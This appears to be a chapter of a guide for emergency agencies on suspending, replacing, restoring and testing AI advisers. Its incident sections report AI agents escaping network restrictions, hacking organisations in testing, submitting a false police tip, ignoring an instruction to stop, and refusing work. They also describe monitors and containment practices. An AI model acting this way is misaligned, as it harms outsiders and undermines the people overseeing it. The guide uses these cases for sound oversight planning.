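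A developer may also suspend a model for safety reasons. On 20 September 2026, one of OpenAI's agents reached an outside chatbot during training, despite restrictions on its network access. OpenAI then said it would pause training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026). Tools let a model do more than write text, such as search the web or run a program.

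This pause appears to have affected OpenAI's own research, not its customers. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI*, a Romanian news report, says OpenAI suspended training and planned to resume research with a new training run. The model involved was still in training, so no agency could have relied on it as a product. OpenAI had also applied an earlier pause, in the summer, to its research computers. Still, any agency whose adviser searches documents would worry about a phrase as broad as "the use of tools", and would need to ask its supplier the same day whether the pause affected its adviser.

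Governments can also prompt a suspension. PBS's *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* links to a report that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, disabled a new model after a White House security directive. An emergency manager cannot control such decisions and may not be notified of them.

A second provider gives some protection, but two products may run on the same model or in the same data centre, so the agency has to check with both suppliers. The agency could also run a smaller model on a computer in the emergency centre. It would probably be less accurate, and staff would need to test it separately, but it could translate messages and fill in forms without the internet. It would still need electricity, so paper remains the last resort.

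### A fallback on paper and radio

Staff can switch to paper quickly if somebody has printed the situation picture every hour. They also need paper copies of maps, forms, the emergency plans and a list of telephone numbers, since the usual directory may be on the failed network. The first 15 minutes might go as follows.

1. The supervisor announces that the adviser is off and gives the time of its last reliable output.
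2. A clerk hands out the latest printed picture, and the planning officer corrects anything that has changed since then.
3. Call-takers write each report on a numbered form with a carbon copy. Dispatch gets the original and planning gets the copy.
4. A scribe keeps one handwritten log and marks confirmed events on a wall map.
5. Crews report by radio at agreed times, using the METHANE headings. The person receiving a message repeats every place name and number.
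6. If the radios fail as well, runners or drivers carry the forms.

Working on paper is slower, so people have to choose what to leave unread. Suppose 400 reports arrive in an hour and two clerks each need two minutes to read and log one. They will get through 60. The commander can decide beforehand that emergency calls and messages from crews come first, then hospitals and shelters, and social media last. Reports of some real emergencies may still go unread. The number of extra clerks an agency can call in will matter more than the design of its forms, and regular practice without the tool makes those clerks faster.

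Without a fallback, staff may turn to chatbots on their own phones, which leaves no shared log. The supervisor's announcement should remind them that the agency's rule on approved tools still applies.

### Federal advice on agents that exceed their instructions

On 16 October 2026, NIST, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, jointly issued *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training and Evaluation*, which recommends ten voluntary practices. It uses "super intelligence", or SI, because, according to ExecutiveGov, a recent executive order tells federal agencies to use that term instead of "artificial intelligence".

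A summary in the National Law Review defines what the agencies call an "SI control incident" as significant uninstructed action by one or more AI agents that compromises the explicit or implicit limits an operator has set on a task, or the measures that keep people in control. Examples include moving physical equipment without permission, contacting outsiders and making unauthorised payments. A near-miss is an event that could foreseeably have become such an incident.

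Before starting an agent, the operator gives it only the access it needs and restricts its network connections to an approved list. Monitors that the agent cannot reach track its activity, and decoys, such as a file that no task requires, reveal when it exceeds its limits. If that happens, the operator shuts it down, pauses similar agents, cancels the passwords it has used and preserves the evidence. People then verify the key facts, and models from a different family check the findings. The operator also informs anyone whose systems the agent has compromised and files any reports the law requires.

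Responding quickly enough is a particular problem. In OpenAI's September incident, Mediafax reports, the monitoring system raised an alert about 15 minutes after the agent reached the outside service, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but the run continued until about two and a half hours had passed. OpenAI also found that some earlier alerts had been rated too low in severity, and that reviewers had sometimes assumed an agent had failed to get out because it had not found the information it was looking for. FedScoop's *Can government and industry prove they're ready for a cyberattack?* describes a similar weakness in an invented attack, in which an analyst sees the problem but does not know who can approve disabling an account. The person who reads an alert should be allowed to stop the system, because otherwise the alert is of little use.

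Software can stop an adviser automatically in some cases. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes software that looks for attempts to escape a test environment. It blocks the action before it happens, ends the task and alerts a person. For an emergency adviser, ordinary software could do the same whenever the adviser tries to contact an address outside its approved list. People can authorise this narrow protection in advance because it only ever stops the adviser.

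CISA aims the practices mainly at organisations that train and test highly capable agents, particularly before release, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*. They may also apply to organisations that use such agents, which could include a county fire service. A wrong evacuation route would usually fall outside the definition, because an adviser that recommends one has not exceeded its instructions. MeriTalk reports that NIST is considering separate guidance on harm from malfunction and misuse but has set no deadline.

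TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by an executive at the security company Mitiga, objects that the practices take the developers' point of view. It reports that four AI companies disclosed about 30 cases of unauthorised action between July and October 2026, and that about half reached an outside party that was not training or testing an agent at the time. It adds that the definition excludes an agent that obeys an attacker's hidden instruction, and that the recommended monitoring omits the accounts and access tokens through which an agent enters other people's systems.

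The objection is partly right. The practices do tell developers to notify the outsiders affected, including those whose systems an agent only passed through, but notification can come late. OpenAI told the Australian government about an intrusion into a medical services portal 84 days after it happened, and Google took about four months to confirm another case. An organisation that deletes its logs after 90 days, as many do, could lose the evidence before anyone notifies it. The Mitiga executive has a commercial interest in more monitoring, but keeping logs for a year is still sensible advice for an emergency agency. The agency should also publish a telephone number that developers can call at night.

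Leaving hidden instructions out of the definition matters less during an emergency. If an adviser starts sending messages, the first step is to disconnect it, whether it acted on its own or an attacker misled it. The distinction affects the later report and perhaps who pays.

### The false tip to Philadelphia police

On the night of 18 July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder through a Philadelphia police website. In the tip, the model claimed to remember seeing someone who matched the description near a street named on the page. Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* notes that the page had not described a suspect.

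According to Anthropic's report, quoted in The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*, the model was generating and carrying out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions told it never to log in, create an account, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but they did not forbid submitting forms. Anthropic believes the model was producing example content and not trying to deceive anyone, though the company may revise this view.

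The tip did little harm because the police department's website flagged it as spam and no detective received it. The department also says that people review every tip before anyone investigates. Anthropic considers the practical effects of this and similar cases minimal, but the police objected to how late they were told. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic under fire as AI model submits false homicide tip* reports that Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September and told the department on 7 October, 81 days after the model sent it, and that the department called the delay unacceptable.

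An emergency agency should list what an adviser may do, because nobody can list everything it must not do. Anthropic's instructions named five forbidden actions, and the model took another unwanted action that was not on the list. An explicit prohibition may also fail. In another of Anthropic's tests, the same model was told to stop before the final submission of a form but submitted it several times, apparently because it expected one more confirmation page. As with the floodgate, a software barrier is safer than an instruction. The adviser could read the weather service, the river gauges and the agency's own files through a gateway that blocks all other addresses and all outgoing forms.

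An adviser without open web access will miss a useful local news report unless somebody gives it a copy, which takes staff time. These drawbacks seem acceptable for a service where a false message could send an ambulance to the wrong town.

Models can also write reports to the authorities without being asked. In an earlier test that CBS News described, a model running a vending-machine business wrote emails reporting a financial crime, then refused to continue working. The emails were never sent. Any agency with a public reporting form may receive a false report from someone else's AI, so Philadelphia's practice of treating each tip as a lead to check is worth copying.

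### Returning the adviser to service

Once the adviser is off, people will want it back, especially if the paper forms are piling up. Under the federal practices, operators should restart an agent only after they have rebuilt it from trusted copies, fixed the weakness it exploited and confirmed that the monitors, logs, network limits and shutdown controls work. They should also record the decision and the remaining risk. An emergency agency can adapt these requirements into a short set of conditions.

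If nobody can explain the failure, the agency should stop using the adviser for the task in which it occurred. After an ordinary outage, the provider's explanation may be enough, but staff still need to test each task. In July OpenAI announced that the main functions of its government workspaces were back, but that some features, including search of past conversations, still did not work. If the adviser acted without instruction, the agency also needs to know which accounts and outside systems it reached. Participants at a NIST workshop warned that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several services, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps*.

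The agency then repeats the case that went wrong. A language model may answer differently each time, so one good answer proves little. If a fault appears in one run out of ten, there is a 59 per cent chance that five runs will all miss it. The agency needs 29 runs to bring that chance below 5 per cent, assuming the runs are independent. Staff should also vary the case, since a repair may work only for the exact wording that failed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused access to a model after internal use revealed failures that its tests had missed, and then built new tests from those failures.

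Staff should deal with the backlog of reports before restarting the adviser. OpenAI has described a 30-minute outage that began when a safety mechanism paused part of its system for allocating computers to models. Other software kept queuing changes based on out-of-date information, and when the pause ended, the changes all took effect at once and put many machines out of service. An adviser restarted after two hours offline could similarly present 200 old reports as new. Staff should load the current situation first, then add the older reports in small batches with their original times.

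For the next hour, the adviser can work alongside the paper system while a planning officer compares the two. The people who use the adviser must confirm that it works. At FirstEnergy, the computer staff thought they had repaired the alarms and never asked the operators whether they were working. If the comparison goes well, the commander signs a log entry that names the tasks the adviser may resume, the remaining risk and what would trigger another suspension.

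A commander whose clerks can't keep up may reasonably restore one low-risk task sooner, such as grouping duplicate reports, as long as somebody still reads the originals. When the adviser has taken an unexplained action, it is usually better to leave it off until the emergency is over. If the provider fixes the problem by supplying a different model, the agency should treat it as a new product and keep it away from live reports until it has passed the same checks as the old one.

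## Testing the arrangement and learning from each use

Even after an AI adviser passes the checks for returning to service, the people who use it may respond no better than they would without it. To find out, an agency has to compare responses with and without the adviser, starting with tests that can't hurt anyone. Before the first test, the commander should write down what result would end the trial, because once an agency has paid for a product and trained its staff, almost any result can look like a reason to continue.

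Emergency managers and researchers interviewed by the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL), a US government research centre, asked for better ways to test new technology, particularly in real emergencies.

### From replays to timed exercises

The easiest test is a replay, in which staff feed the adviser the original reports from an old incident, in order and with their original times, and compare its summaries and advice with what people later established. A benchmark score such as EDM-Bench's can help an agency choose which models to replay, but only a replay uses the agency's own reports. Recent local incidents are best, since a model's training data may include accounts of a famous disaster and how it ended. However much data it uses, a replay can't show what the advice would have changed. If the adviser recommends closing a road that in fact stayed open, every later report still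 comes from a flood in which the road was open.

The adviser can then run during a real response, receiving live calls and messages, without showing its output to anyone directing the response. An evaluator later compares that output with the staff's log. This tests the adviser under bad radio reception, lost connections and sudden rushes of messages. If the adviser flags someone in danger whom the staff seem to have missed, the evaluator must check the original report and tell the supervisor, even though this spoils part of the test. The agency needs to set this rule in advance. Large emergencies are rare, so most of the evidence will come from ordinary storms and busy weekends.

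Neither test involves anyone using the advice. The later tests have to include people because software can outperform staff without helping them much, as happened in the Copenhagen cardiac arrest trial.

In a tabletop exercise, the people who would manage an emergency talk through an invented one, usually without time pressure. They may discover that two officials both believe they approve warnings, or that nobody on the night shift knows how to start the fallback. *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026) describes 60-minute role-play sessions in which a fictional AI system fails. Brennen's employer, In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves US intelligence agencies, analysed 169 publicly reported AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 and found that 95 per cent involved no attacker. Although those incidents predate prompt injection, an exercise in which the adviser makes a mistake on its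 own deserves at least as much time as one in which a hacker attacks it.

The last test is a timed exercise in which some teams have the adviser and others don't. The organisers draw lots to decide which teams get it, and the other teams keep their usual tools and receive the same hours of training. A better design has each team handle two different emergencies, one with the adviser and one without, with half the teams using the adviser first. The people who score the results should not know which teams had it.

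The scenario needs a correct answer that the organisers know and the adviser does not. *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (2026) studied groups whose members each held part of the information about several candidates and could identify the best one only by pooling what they knew. It compared groups that had no language model with groups in which a model assisted individuals or the whole group. The model could not see the candidates' details, so it could help the discussion but not supply the answer. Organisers of an emergency exercise could similarly give the police, the hospital and the water company different information about the same invented flood.

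Organisers can also track progress at fixed points. *Multimodal Analytics of Cybersecurity Crisis Preparation Exercises* (2026) analyses 23 teams (76 learners) from exercises in the Czech Republic and Estonia. The teams worked through up to 18 milestones in the same order, which made the teams easier to compare.

Few counties can find 23 teams. Suppose a county has six pairs of teams, and only one team in each pair uses the adviser. If the adviser made no difference, the teams using it would still have about an 11 per cent chance of winning at least five of the six contests. An exercise this small is useful for finding problems but gives weak evidence of a benefit, so neighbouring agencies should run the same exercise and combine their results.

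Comparing teams can also persuade people without providing much evidence. Domestic Preparedness describes an exercise in Chicopee, Massachusetts, in which two groups faced the same emergency with different preparations. The contrast motivated participants to prepare, but the organisers had chosen what each group would have, so their assumptions partly determined the result.

### Planted errors and a missing adviser

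Planted errors can test a whole team as well as a single approver. In an invented example, a team receives 20 recommendations, three of them wrong. One sends ambulances over a closed bridge, one relies on an expired report, and one leaves out a campsite. Another three are correct but surprising, so the team can't do well just by rejecting anything unusual. Many more errors would put the team on guard and make it look more careful than it normally is. Afterwards, the organisers should tell everyone which advice they planted and remove it from the agency's records.

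In another exercise, the organisers turn off the adviser halfway through to test whether staff can switch to paper. In a harder version, the screen stays on but stops updating, and the organisers time how long it takes anyone to notice. They then compare the team with one that worked on paper from the start. If the team that lost the adviser has a worse picture of the situation half an hour later, it has probably come to depend on the tool, and it needs more practice without it before a real emergency.

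### What to measure

The organisers should define the measures before the exercise, because it is easy to find a flattering one afterwards.

| Measure | How to count it |
|---|---|
| Time to a correct situation picture | Minutes until the team's written account contains every essential fact on the answer key and no serious false statement |
| Serious errors accepted | Wrong recommendations that the team followed and that could have killed someone or caused permanent loss |
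| Good advice rejected | Correct recommendations that the team refused or left until too late, without a sound reason |
| Decisions reversed in time | Wrong decisions that the team undid before the harm became permanent, shown beside the total number of wrong decisions |
| Workload | Each person's rating of mental effort at set times, and how long they take to answer a routine radio call |

The fourth measure needs the total number of wrong decisions as well as the percentage reversed. A team that reverses nine of ten wrong decisions scores 90%, and a team that fails to reverse its only wrong decision scores 0%, but each leaves one mistake uncorrected. The workload rating should include the people who check the adviser's drafts, since a tool can save a commander's time while taking up more of a planning officer's.

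Speed is easy to measure but can mislead. In a 2025 US Air Force exercise called DASH 2, software helped crews match weapons to targets. According to the Department of War's early figures, the software needed under ten seconds to make a recommendation and came up with 30 times as many options as teams working without it. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to roughly 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each would need 50 minutes to read the solutions to one problem. The headline of The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* also mentions false outputs.

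A later experiment in the series provides better evidence. Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *Human machine teaming in battle management* again emphasises speed, with options arriving in tens of seconds instead of minutes. But Breaking Defense (2026) reports that the Air Force also counted errors, and that at least one of the AI tools from half a dozen companies made fewer errors than military staff from the United States, Canada and Britain. This is an advantage, though a buyer choosing a tool before seeing the results might not have chosen that one. The experiment also compared tools against people, so it can't show how well a commander does with a tool's help.

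An AI adviser can make a search more efficient without saving more people. *LLM-Mediated Human-AI Interaction in Search and Rescue* (2026) tested a language model's support in a simulated search and rescue. Participants who had that support found victims in fewer steps and earned higher scores, but they did not rescue significantly more victims, and changes in their pupils suggested greater mental load or arousal. Fewer steps could matter a great deal in a real search, where crews tire and victims get cold, but an agency that measured only efficiency would have missed the other two results.

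### How many clean runs are enough

Suppose an agency replays 60 independent incidents and the adviser has no serious failure. At 95 per cent confidence, the agency can rule out only serious failure rates above about 4.9 per cent. An adviser with that failure rate would still have about a one in 20 chance of getting through all 60 replays without a serious failure, because 0.951^60 is about 0.05.

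A shortcut called the rule of three, which the Canadian statistician Hanley published in 1983, gives almost the same answer. It divides three by the number of clean runs, so 60 clean runs give an upper limit of 5 per cent on the failure rate. Showing that the rate is below 1 per cent takes about 300 clean runs. If one run fails, the agency needs about 470 runs in total, with no second failure. Surgeons face the same problem with a new operation, and *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* urges them to learn the rule.

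The meaning of a failure rate also depends on what counts as a run. If each run is a single recommendation and 1 per cent of runs end in serious failure, an emergency with 100 independent recommendations would have a 63 per cent chance of at least one serious failure.

These limits are worst cases, not best estimates. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that using them as cautious estimates can backfire in later calculations. For example, an agency that treated 5 per cent as the adviser's expected failure rate might reject a tool that would save lives. Winkler and colleagues recommend combining the test results with whatever else is known, such as how often similar products have failed.

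Similar scenarios provide less evidence than their number suggests because they tend to miss the same failures. If an agency replays ten floods 30 times each, it has 300 runs but only ten floods. If no caller in those floods spoke a second language, none of the runs can show whether the adviser fails with callers who do. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs by dividing the total by 1 + (*m* − 1) × *r*, where *m* is the number of runs per flood and *r* measures how alike the results from one flood are, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. With *m* at 30 and an invented *r* of 0.2, the divisor is 6.8, so the 300 runs provide about as much evidence as 44 independent ones.

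| Clean runs | Worth this many independent runs | Highest failure rate still plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 60 different incidents | 60 | 4.9% |
| 300 different incidents | 300 | 1.0% |
| 10 floods, 30 runs each, with *r* at 0.2 | about 44 | about 7% |
| 10 floods, 30 runs each, with identical results | 10 | 26% |

Repeating the same flood exercise helps staff find out whether the adviser's answers vary. Once they know that, they will learn more from exercises involving a chemical leak, a hospital power cut or a flood in another county. If the supplier changes the model, the earlier exercises provide little evidence of how the new one will perform.

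Software can run 300 replays in a few days, but an agency that held four timed exercises a year would need 75 years to complete 300. No agency can therefore use its own exercises to show that its staff and adviser together almost never make a serious mistake. Agencies also have to limit the harm a mistake can do, by keeping the adviser away from controls and choosing reversible actions where they can.

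### The Pacific Northwest exercises

PNNL has run two series of exercises with emergency operations centres, the rooms from which officials coordinate a response. In 2024 it held tabletop exercises in Madison, Wisconsin; Nashua, New Hampshire; and Seattle. Emergency managers, first responders and academic researchers discussed an extreme, futuristic emergency with a technological complication (Lesperance, Bartholomew and colleagues, 2024, *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research Final Summary Report*). The discussions helped PNNL define eight ideas for future centres, including systems that keep working when parts fail, and closer teamwork between people and machines.

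The second series took place in Nashua, Boulder and Seattle in March and April 2025. *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Betzsold, Otte and colleagues, 2025) lists participants from emergency management, fire services, police, the coast guard, utilities, universities and healthcare, but gives no total. Small groups first agreed what any new tool must achieve and avoid. In pairs, they then listed the hardest and most tedious parts of their work and designed imaginary tools from cards describing what a tool could do, what it would look like and how people would control it. Finally, they considered how each tool might cause harm.

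The groups produced 13 designs, including tools for drafting alerts and collecting material for after-action reviews. Their most common reason for not adopting a tool was that staff would not know how to use it. They thought people learn best with tools they use in their everyday work, although everyday use could also cause them to lose skills. The participants feared relying too much on AI and liked the comparison with a highly capable intern, who follows directions and whose supervisor reviews the work before it takes effect.

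PNNL chose participants partly for their interest in the programme, and limited the 2025 sessions to mitigation, the long-term work of reducing damage from future disasters. A later programme summary, *Emergency Management of Tomorrow Research* (Barr, Lesperance and colleagues, 2025), describes these sessions as brainstorming. The sessions are good evidence of what practitioners want and fear, but nobody measured whether an AI tool improved a response.

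### A simulated evacuation at a university

*What Makes LLM Agent Simulations Useful for Policy Practice?* (Li, Das and Shirado, 2025) describes a longer project that went from an early prototype to changes in procedure. The researchers worked with five members of a university's emergency and communications staff from May 2024 to August 2025. They built a simulated crowd in which a language model decided what each person would do and say, while ordinary software controlled movement.

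The first version of the simulation had 100 students reacting online to a lockdown. The staff doubted its value because they had no way to check it against a real event. The researchers switched to evacuating the annual graduation ceremony, which the staff could watch, and increased the crowd to 500 and then 3,000. The staff found the third version credible enough to use recordings of it to train volunteers for the May 2025 ceremony.

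At the ceremony, the researchers saw that the simulation had left out relatives and friends, who made up more than half the crowd. The worst congestion formed near the family seating as students went to find them. The researchers added families to the simulation, bringing its crowd to nearly 13,000. One official said the new version matched the roughly 20 minutes that people normally take to leave.

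The team then simulated severe weather and a bomb threat, and measured how long it took 80 per cent of the crowd to leave. Moving the volunteers made little difference. Opening an unused exit cut the time by 23 per cent in the severe weather scenario, and the university began a formal review of whether it could open that exit. It adopted proposals to train volunteers to guide distant groups as well as nearby ones during a local threat, and to use different procedures for different emergencies. The 23 per cent figure doesn't measure the benefit of either adopted change.

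Li and colleagues argue that people can first check a simulation against routine events and then use it to explore rarer ones. An AI adviser can be tested the same way, on ordinary storms before a major flood. But the staff had trusted the third version before anyone added the families, and a frightened crowd may behave quite differently. The 80 per cent measure also leaves out the last 2,600 people, who may include many of those least able to use stairs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test whether the changes make anyone safer in an emergency. They suggest checking whether the training changes how volunteers behave in drills, and an agency could do this within a year.

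### The log for an after-action review

An after-action review is a meeting and report in which an organisation works out what happened in a response and what to change. PNNL's participants told Betzsold and colleagues that these reports usually leave out the first 24 hours and fail to connect decisions with their outcomes. People write down what they can find or remember, and what their leaders want included.

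A log that starts with the first report can fill much of this gap. The table shows an entry for the invented care home at Mill Lane, where the adviser recommended moving only the nine residents who needed electrical equipment.

| Field | Example entry |
|---|---|
| Inputs | The river reading of 3.1 metres at 3:40 p.m., the forecast, the numbers of the reports used and the exact request |
| Model version | The model's name and version, with the instructions and settings in force that day |
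| Advice | Option B, with a 30 per cent chance of water entering the building, shown at 3:52 |
| Human decision | The named official ordered Option A, moving everyone, at 4:20 |
| Reason | The generator failed a test at 4:05, so nobody could rely on power upstairs |
| Outcome | Everyone reached the rest centre by 7:40. The river peaked at 3.9 metres. The road flooded, but the building stayed dry. |

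Software can fill in the first three fields. A scribe adds the decision and the reason as the official decides, because people can easily invent a better reason a week later. Someone else records the outcome afterwards. The model version matters because reviewers may want to repeat the request, and a newer model could give a different answer. The log should also keep advice that nobody followed, so that reviewers can count how much good advice people rejected.

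PNNL's participants worried that recording conversations would make decision-makers less open, and that a leaked review could start a rush to assign blame. Logging short written reasons instead of recording continuous audio reduces the first risk, though it loses detail that investigators might want. The agency can say in advance who will read the log and that the review is for learning, but it should not promise secrecy that a court could overrule.

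### Judging decisions without hindsight

People who know how an emergency ended tend to overestimate how foreseeable the ending was. At Mill Lane, a reviewer who learns first that the building stayed dry may call the full evacuation unnecessary. But the official knew only that the generator had failed, the road might soon flood and there was roughly a 30 per cent chance of water getting in.

The agency can limit the outcome's influence on reviewers by hiding it until they have judged the decision. Two reviewers separately read the log up to the moment of the decision, write down what they would have done and rate the official's choice. They should also review some decisions that ended well, because a careless decision can succeed by luck. Staff who took part in the response will already know the outcome, so at least one reviewer should come from another agency.

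A single outcome also can't show whether a probability was right. If the adviser gives an event a 30 per cent chance on 20 separate occasions, the event should happen about six times. If it happens 12 times, the adviser is probably underestimating the danger, and officials should know this before they rely on its next forecast. When an official rejected the adviser's advice, reviewers often can't know what following it would have achieved, and they should record that as unknown.

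The review should name the person responsible for each change and set a date for testing it. Brennen recommends that an organisation's policy on AI incidents state who will revise the procedures. Staff can add the reports behind every serious mistake to the set of replays they use to test each new version of the adviser. They should also set aside a few incidents that they never use to adjust the adviser's instructions. If the adviser does well on the familiar incidents but poorly on these, the adjustments have fixed old cases without making it more reliable.
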